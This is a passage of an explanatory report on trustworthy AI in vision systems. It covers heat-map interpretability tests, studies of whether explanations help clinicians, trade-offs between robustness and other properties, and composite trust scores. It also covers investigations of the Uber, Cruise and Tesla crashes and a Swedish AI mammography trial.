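A robustness test can show that a detector fails in fog, but not what in the image misled it. Researchers look for the cause with interpretability methods. For vision models, these are mainly heat maps, explanations in terms of human concepts, and models whose workings people can read directly.

Heat maps, the saliency maps in EASA's landing-camera example, highlight the most influential parts of an image. Some methods calculate them from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel or a value inside the network changed slightly. Others cover or shuffle a patch of the image and record how the output changes. Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra note in *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis* that covering patches takes a lot of computation and that the result depends on what covers them.

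Concept-based methods measure how strongly a human concept, such as "wheel" or "legs", affects a model's output. Zuluaga and colleagues warn that the model's version of a concept may not match the human one. For example, a pedestrian detector's concept of "legs" might respond to any pair of upright posts.

A readable model needs no separate explanation. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes one that identifies birds and aircraft from parts of the image. Each part and each pair of parts adds an amount to the score for a possible answer. On 5,794 bird photographs, these amounts added up to the model's scores to within rounding error. The model correctly named 92 percent of the birds in a sample of 200, so a readable model can also be accurate. Users still have to work out what the model recognises in each part.

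### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, describe the steps of Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last set of these grids and calculates how much the score for one answer, such as "collapsed lung", would change with the value in each cell. It averages these gradients over each grid to get a weight for the pattern, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

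w(k) = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y / ∂A(k, i, j)

Heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ w(k) × A(k, i, j)), summed over all patterns k

Here y is the score and A(k, i, j) is the strength of pattern k in cell (i, j). The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

The enlargement makes the map look more precise than it is. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual networks end with a seven-by-seven grid, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs that Cedro and Chlebus used, the area that experts had marked averaged 709 pixels, less than one cell.

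Setting negative values to zero also removes the regions that lowered the score, which may be the ones an investigator most wants to see after a detector misses a pedestrian.

### Whether a map describes the model

Grad-CAM produces a map for any network, good or bad, so researchers need a way to check that the map reflects what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test for this. They were concerned that a map could look convincing merely because it traced the outlines of objects, which a program can do without any information about the network.

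To test whether a heat map reflects what a network has learned, the tester makes a map, then replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and makes a new map each time. The network soon does no better than guessing, so if the map hardly changes, it can't have been explaining what the network had learned. In a second version, the tester trains the network on shuffled labels and checks whether the maps differ from those made with the correct labels. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), two older methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, fail the test with random weights.

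Newer methods often pass the randomisation test. For the bird model in *Keeping Parts Honest*, randomising the final stage cut accuracy from 92 to 1.5 percent, and the correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found that the maps for another model built to be readable had little similarity before and after randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check because randomising from the output end has known shortcomings.

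An explanation needs to depend on the network's learned weights, but this doesn't guarantee that it points to the right place. Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining a network on a large image collection made its explanations depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently make them point to the right place. They compared 11 networks, with 7 to 303 million parameters, on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. They used five explanation methods and measured how well each explanation matched the area people had marked as relevant. In most comparisons, larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

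Some networks predicted well even though their maps hardly overlapped the marked area. The network may have relied on something else, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, or the map may have been wrong about a network that did use the lung. The overlap score can't distinguish between the two. The score also depends on the target's size. A map that ranked pixels at random would put about 30 percent of its top pixels on the pet, but only 1.4 percent on the collapsed lung.

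Deletion tests compare the map with the model's behaviour directly. The tester removes the patches that the map ranks highest, and if the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on seven heat-map methods for a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They used 116 test scans and several ways of removing a patch. The table gives the average confidence over the deletion process, so lower is better.

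| Order in which patches disappear | Patches painted black | Patches removed from the model's calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best maps were barely better than a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse. This is probably because an MRI scan with black squares is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's confidence falls sharply whichever patches are blacked out. With three possible answers, 0.355 is close to the one third expected from guessing. When Poolpol and colleagues removed the patches from the model's calculations instead, all three methods clearly beat the random order.

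They also found that looking at the maps is a poor substitute for testing them. In a malignant case, all the methods that explain a particular answer highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed considerably. The model classified only 57 percent of scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a more accurate model. The effect of black patches, however, is a problem with the test itself and probably applies more widely.

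### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful heat map may not improve the decisions of the person who sees it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that heat maps and similar methods were the most common explanations, used in 37 studies. Clinicians tended to rate them highly in questionnaires, but the most rigorous studies of clinicians' decisions had less favourable results.

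In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5 percent of cases correctly on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's answer, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map. The researchers concluded that the heat map added no accuracy. When the heat map prompted surgeons to change their decision, 31 percent of the changes were wrong.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already studied the images once before they saw the maps, which may be why they were faster and more accurate the second time. The maps also show where the model detects a possible tumour, so part of the gain may come from seeing the model's prediction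 rather than an explanation of it.

Explanations would be most valuable when the AI is wrong, but the evidence on whether they help then is discouraging. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were given a deliberately biased AI and its explanations. The bias caused the drop, and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise that bias.

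Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88 percent of whom considered it important that an AI explain its diagnosis. They preferred a box around the abnormality combined with a written report. But across all the kinds of explanation in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. This doesn't prove that the explanations increased their trust, since they might have trusted the same diagnoses without any.

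The effect of an explanation also depends on its kind and on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. In one, radiologists improved more with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations that compared it with typical examples. In the other, less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. Without an interface that made them think before accepting the AI's answer, people often deferred to it even when it was wrong. The paper describes such an interface as a possible remedy.

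People may also use explanations in ways the designers did not intend. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians saw a heat map and a separate rating of each facial region's relevance. They rated the two very similarly for usefulness and used their names interchangeably. An expert suggested that one map had helped because it drew attention to the slant of a patient's eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. In that case, the map showed a specialist where to look for a sign they could verify, and the network's reason for choosing the region hardly mattered.

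These results don't transfer easily to driving, because a doctor can study an image for minutes. At 70 km/h, a driver who looked at a heat map for two seconds would travel 39 metres, which is farther than SMIRK needs to stop. A display that continuously marked the pedestrians a car had detected might help a driver notice sooner that it had missed one, but it would also give the driver another reason to look away from the road.

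### Debugging, certification and operation

Documents that call for "interpretability" rarely specify whether it is meant for a developer looking for faults, a certifier deciding whether to approve a system, or an operator who has to act. The experiments support these uses to different degrees.

The case for using saliency maps is strongest in debugging, although most of the support is indirect. A developer can examine thousands of maps without having to believe any of them, because experiments can test what they suggest. If the maps suggest that a network relies on a label in the corner of an X-ray, the developer can cover the label and measure whether the predictions change. However, a map that looks sensible doesn't rule out a fault. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites research showing that a plausible map need not reveal why a model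 works poorly in a new place.

A certifier needs evidence about all the conditions in which a system will work, and heat maps provide little of it. Each map covers only one image, and the ranking of heat-map methods depends on the test used to compare them, so an applicant could choose the test that favours its preferred method. Small changes to an image can also alter the map without altering the prediction. A readable model with exact contributions gives a certifier more reliable information to check, but the contributions still don't show how often the model is wrong. Heat maps could help a reviewer find reasons to doubt a safety case, but they can rarely resolve those doubts.

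The evidence that explanations help operators work faster is stronger than the evidence that they protect against the AI's mistakes. Explanations seem most useful when the operator can check them against the image, as with the runway corners on the landing camera's display. Any study of this use should also compare the saliency map with the model's own confidence score, which usually takes much less computation to produce. As recently as November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* found no earlier work making this comparison for individual errors when a model moved between hospitals.

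### Training for one property at the expense of another

Interpretability may also conflict with other properties on the official lists. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) examined fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty (how well a model indicates when its output may be wrong). Cresswell checked each pair in both directions for evidence that improving one property harms the other, and found some evidence in all 20 cases.

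This shows that conflicts are widespread, but not how often they occur or how large they are. Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions, usually considering one popular technique per property, and gives few effect sizes. He mentions safety only briefly and does not include it among the five properties.

The most relevant technique for vision is adversarial training. For each training image, the software searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

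the average over training images of max L(θ; x′, y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the model's error, x′ the altered image, y the correct label and ε the largest alteration allowed.

According to the studies Cresswell cites, adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a standard detector misses 3 percent of ordinary pedestrians and 90 percent of those wearing an adversarial pattern, and adversarial training changes these figures to 5 and 40 percent. The more robust detector would miss more pedestrians overall if fewer than one in 26 wore such a pattern. A carmaker might still want it, because attackers can choose when and where to strike, but the carmaker would have to justify missing more ordinary pedestrians.

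Adversarial training also widens the differences in accuracy between classes, partly because some classes are harder to recognise. These classes are often kinds of object rather than groups of people, so a wider gap isn't necessarily unfair. But it could be dangerous in a car, for example if the model lost more accuracy on cyclists than on lorries.

Adversarial training has two other side effects that could matter for a hospital. Some models indicate uncertainty by giving a list of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Adversarial training makes these lists longer, even for unaltered images, and people do better with shorter ones. Adversarial training can also make it easier to find out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. One study of six defences against adversarial attacks found that all six made such privacy attacks more successful.

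Robustness and interpretability are the clearest example of properties that reinforce each other. Adversarial training often makes the features a network learns from images easier for people to interpret. The same training could therefore make a vision model more robust and more interpretable while lowering its accuracy on ordinary images. The gain in interpretability doesn't hold for other kinds of data, where robust features may not match anything people perceive.

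Zuluaga and colleagues go further and treat robustness as the foundation of every other property in medical imaging. For example, a radiologist can't oversee a model effectively if its performance is unpredictable. This is plausible, but they propose a framework for organising the field and don't measure whether the benefits outweigh the conflicts.

Many of the conflicts may come from particular techniques rather than the properties themselves. Cresswell asks theorists to prove which conflicts no technique can avoid. In the meantime, he advises developers to rank the properties before they start and to measure all of them after every change.

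### One score for trustworthiness

Once developers have measured several properties, someone has to decide which combination is best. Confiance.ai, a four-year research programme funded by the French government and large companies, proposed combining the measurements into one assessment. Delaborde (2022) presented plans for an "overall score of trustworthiness" but acknowledged that many aspects of trust can't be measured directly.

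*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method. Assessors arrange the attributes in a tree, choose a measure for each, convert every result to a scale from 0 to 1, and combine the results according to the stakeholders' preferences. The conversion is difficult because the attributes have different units. In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues compare this problem to combining "oranges and apples". Explainability is especially hard to convert because it has no agreed scale and people have to judge it.

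The programme's successor applied the idea to photographs of welds in Renault car bodies. The model labels each weld "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown", and a human operator checks any weld not labelled "OK". The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* requires that the model never label a defective weld "OK". Only 1.4 percent of the photographs show defects, so a program that labelled every weld "OK" would be right on 98.6 percent of them.

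The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives a very low score to a program that always answers "OK", because it penalizes a missed defect by 3,000 and a false alarm by 30. Explainability was on the original list of criteria, where it meant helping the operator find the defect faster, but the final score is a weighted average of six other attributes.

Two imaginary components show how the average can hide a serious failure. Component A is perfect except on types of weld not in its training data, where it passes every defective weld and scores 0. Component B scores 90 on everything.

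| Attribute | Weight | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on familiar welds | 0.30 | 100 | 90 |
| Robustness to blur, light, rotation and shifts | 0.25 | 100 | 90 |
| Recognising unsuitable images | 0.20 | 100 | 90 |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | 100 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar types of weld | 0.05 | 0 | 90 |
| Gradual change in the images | 0.05 | 100 | 90 |
| **Weighted average** | | **95** | **90** |
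| **Lowest attribute** | | **0** | **90** |

The protocol describes scores of about 95 to 99 as "very good" and about 90 as "good", so Component A ranks higher. Yet among 1,000 welds of an unfamiliar type, A would pass all of the roughly 14 defective ones. At the protocol's basic costs, that would cost about 42,400, twice as much as sending all 1,000 to the operator. The robustness score is itself an average in which rotation counts for a fifth, so a component that failed completely on rotated images would also lose only five points.

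The low weight may be sensible if the factory always retrains the model before introducing a new type of weld. In that case, the factory should set and enforce a rule that the model is used only on familiar types, because a five-point deduction does not prevent its use on new ones.

The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that entrants in a public competition raised the trust score for this task from 30 to 85, with more than a thousand submissions. The total alone doesn't show what improved, because a component could reach 85 while scoring zero for uncertainty.

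The Confiance.ai researchers recognised part of the problem. Mattioli and colleagues criticised weighted sums for assuming that attributes are independent and suggested the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every combination of attributes. To calculate it, one sorts the scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to s₆, sets s₀ to zero, and adds up

(sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) × μ(Sᵢ), for i = 1 to 6

where Sᵢ is the set of attributes from the i-th score upwards and μ is that set's weight. For Component A, only one term remains, 100 times the weight of the five attributes without unfamiliar welds. With ordinary weights, this is 95. If the assessors decide that the other five are worth only 0.3 without it, A scores 30. The method can therefore express a veto, but only if the assessors think of it beforehand, and with six attributes they have 62 weights to choose.

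*Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the programme, bases the combination on a kind of arithmetic that replaces addition with a maximum or minimum. A minimum would give Component A a score of 0.

*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for AI agents, uses a simpler rule, a weighted average of ten scores that is capped at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores falls below 30. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* describes a weld inspector that reflects a similar choice. Its method consistently avoids catastrophic failures, though it isn't the best in every setting.

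The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as it does for the two components. *UPLB Intersectional Fairness Score* shows that it can also lead to conflicting conclusions when researchers combine measurements of bias. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) recommends that certificates report the correlations among a score's components and the kinds of disturbance used in the robustness tests. This would help a buyer judge how precise the score is, but not whether a high score in one area should make up for a failure in another.

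Good scores on other properties usually shouldn't offset a failure that can injure people. The requirement that a model never pass a defective weld is a constraint, like those Koopman proposes for autonomous vehicles, and no weight in an average can express it. If there were a maximum miss rate for each type of weld, Component A would exceed it on unfamiliar welds. Renault could then use the average to compare Component B with any other components that had met every limit.

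## Crash investigations and clinical trials

Unlike a set of test images, a crash on a public road can show how a perception error combines with tracking, planning, braking and human behavior. Investigators of a few crashes have published enough detail to reconstruct, almost second by second, what the sensors registered and what the software did next. These records help determine which property of trustworthy AI was missing and whether it would have prevented the harm.

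### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

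The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the software combined data from all three kinds of sensor to classify objects. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. She becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. The other sensors therefore gave much more warning than that camera could have.

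| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Keeps its speed, about 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
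| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Every time it changed the classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could no longer detect that she was moving. For about four seconds, it treated a woman walking towards the car's lane as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as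 a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After the second had passed, it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

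The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time.

Robustness is the most obvious missing property, because a classifier that reliably recognised a person pushing a bicycle might have saved her. But even without a correct classification, a tracker that kept her earlier positions could have detected that something was moving sideways into the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep these positions and allow for pedestrians anywhere on a road, and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber made several changes at once,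 the simulation doesn't show which of them would have been enough.

Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency, and Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. Under that limit, even if the brakes had responded immediately, the car would have hit her at roughly 49 km/h. With the limit Uber adopted later, which is four times as high, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

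Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. False alarms therefore contributed to a design that failed to brake for a real person. This complicates Ceccarelli and Montecchi's division, which associates false alarms with reliability and missed objects with safety.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is more convincing because real sensors had to detect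 a moving dummy with a bicycle. The same model of Volvo, at the same speed, either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

An independent braking system would therefore probably have saved the woman or reduced her injuries. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to guard components that nobody fully understands, although the Volvo system also had to recognise people, so it was more complex than the guards they prefer.

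The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It recorded operators on video but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

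On the official lists, most of these failures come under human oversight and accountability. Improving the detector could make oversight worse, because people become poorer at noticing a system's failures as the failures become rarer, according to research the NTSB cites. If a carmaker halves its detector's misses, drivers may catch a smaller share of the remaining ones than before.

The investigators found the cause with little help from interpretability. They had a log of classifications and predicted paths, but the report doesn't explain why the software classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. They could still establish that the software discarded her earlier positions, because engineers had written that rule. An explanation of the classifier's outputs might have helped Uber improve it, but good records and a tracker with readable rules were enough to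 identify the dangerous design.

### The robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report by the consultancy Exponent.

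Neither the legal review nor the technical report is as independent as the NTSB's investigation. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The legal review, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, leaves the assessment of the vehicles' safety to technical experts, and the technical report contains many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

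The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman had entered that crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi had been tracking her for about 30 seconds. It correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time and accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in the lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

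Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the robotaxi predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, she ended up in the robotaxi's lane. By then the robotaxi recognised her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something occupied the space ahead, but it had barely slowed when it hit her at 30 km/h.

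According to Koopman, the technical report found that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Even at a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 3.8 metres to stop, leaving about a third of a second to detect her, decide to brake and apply the brakes. Slowing down earlier would have been more realistic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* says the same report found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The car may not have been able to predict her exact path, but someone stuck in traffic one lane away is still a reason to slow down.

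#### The second movement

The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. According to Cruise's recall filing, the location of an impact helped determine whether the car stayed where it was or pulled out of traffic, and the software could select the wrong response after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

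Just before the impact, the car's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. Only her raised leg was visible to the lidar, according to the technical report, as quoted by The Autopian. But a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. As with the end-to-end driving models that Sahu and colleagues tested, a working sensor provided no protection when the software failed to use its data.

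The car stopped because of a much simpler signal. The woman's body was making one wheel spin at a different speed from the others, and a diagnostic program detected a problem with the car's movement, without detecting a person. If the program had not stopped the car, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Greater robustness to partly hidden people might have prevented the dragging. A rule that the car must stay where it is after a collision until a person has checked the scene would also have prevented it, without better vision. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Such a rule has a drawback, since stationary robotaxis had already blocked traffic and emergency crews in the city. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced the decision to make the car pull over. If so, an attempt to reduce one danger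 increased another, although waiting a few seconds for the remote staff would have obstructed traffic very little.

The technical report found no hardware or software failure, and Uber's system had reported none during its trip. Both crashes resemble the cases the car industry wrote ISO 21448 to cover, where equipment works as designed but the design can't handle the situation.

#### What regulators knew

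By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The legal review concludes that Cruise meant to disclose it by playing a full video to officials and letting the "video speak for itself". In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

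Official lists usually discuss transparency as a property of the AI system, but here the company wasn't transparent about a crash. Better disclosure could have helped regulators protect other people during the three weeks that Cruise kept its other robotaxis on the road, though it could not have prevented this woman's injuries.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Uber and Cruise used lidar alongside cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. It steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

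NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The person who died was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the next stage, an engineering analysis, covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million.

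In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Apparently, the perception system wasn't robust enough to glare and airborne obscurants, and the software meant to recognise this problem didn't do so in time. Both relied on the same cameras, so the same fog or dust could defeat both. The detectors in Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign test had a similar weakness, since all five failed to detect the sign. An earlier warning might have prevented some of the crashes, but only if the drivers had used the extra time. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second, and a driver may need that second just to react.

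Tesla has developed an update to the warning software and concluded that it might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weak evidence that the update fixes the problem, because those three crashes might still have happened and the other six would have been unchanged.

Radar might have helped with the undetected vehicles, because fog and glare interfere with it much less than with cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demands everything connected with a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but it is little evidence of how many crashes radar would have prevented. Radar isn't sufficient to prevent a crash, since Uber's car detected the woman in Tempe by radar first and still hit her.

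In the same letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and whether the company's public statements match what the system can do. In one statement, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who trust these claims have less reason to take over in fog, which makes an untrustworthy system more dangerous. It isn't known whether any of the drivers in the nine crashes had read such statements. NHTSA says only that they may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

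The letter, dated 2 July 2026, contained 24 numbered requests and gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. A decision on a recall was therefore unlikely before the autumn. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, according to Jalopnik, but it doesn't establish that the vehicles have a defect. NHTSA also wants to know how often the warning software is right and wrong, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility have made the system miss more real hazards. Uber suppressed braking because of the same trade-off.

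### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with screening that used AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with the highest score went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

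The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group (roughly 93 women). This was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase.

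The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case a 20 percent increase in interval cancers. The upper limit was 18 percent, so the AI group narrowly passed. The trial provides good evidence that AI doesn't lead to many more interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so AI support did not raise the rate of false alarms.

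The detection percentages need careful interpretation because they count cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers in the AI group and 263 in the other, a difference of 76, while interval cancers differed by only about 11. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers would probably have fallen much more. Some were presumably slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. But the improvement was in invasive cancers, not "in-situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless findings probably don't explain all of it.

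#### The part played by interpretability and robustness

This evidence hardly depended on interpretability, and nobody had to understand why the network gave a particular score. The software gave radiologists a risk score and marked suspicious areas, but every woman in the AI group was screened with both. Without a third group screened with only one of them, the trial can't show whether marking suspicious areas improved the radiologists' decisions. Studies of explanations in medical imaging have had mixed results on that question.

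Robustness played a larger but still limited part. Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement in detection was consistent across ages and breast densities, which is a useful check because dense tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that detection in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without it. However, this comparison covers natural variation among patients in one screening programme and doesn't measure how the software would perform with a different scanner, a faulty image or deliberate tampering.

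A hospital could still reasonably give the trial more weight than a good score on damaged images or a convincing heat map, because the trial measured diagnoses in women who went to ordinary screening and tested the radiologists and the software together. A hospital with similar patients and equipment has to decide whether to use the software under much the same conditions. A hospital with different scanners has more reason to ask for robustness tests before it relies on the Swedish result.

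### Causes and rates

Crash investigators start with an injury and work backwards, so they learn a great deal about one drive but little about the many drives on which the same flaw did no harm. Uber's software may have reclassified objects thousands of times without the car hitting anyone. Investigators established that this behaviour could contribute to a death, but not how often it would.

The missing rate is hard to get from ordinary driving. Uber's test cars had driven the 18-kilometre route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and the company's records from September 2016 until the crash show no automated car hitting a pedestrian. By Patel and Jung's formula, 50,000 independent trips without such a collision would show, with a 5 percent error probability, only that the rate was below about one in 16,700 trips, or one in 300,000 kilometres. At that rate, someone who drove 20,000 kilometres a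 year would hit a pedestrian about once every 15 years. The calculation also assumes that Uber's software didn't change between trips.

The nine Tesla crashes don't give a rate either, because we don't know how far the 3.2 million vehicles drove with FSD switched on, or how much of that distance was in fog, dust or glare. NHTSA also believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but a fair comparison with human drivers would also need their crash rate in similar visibility.

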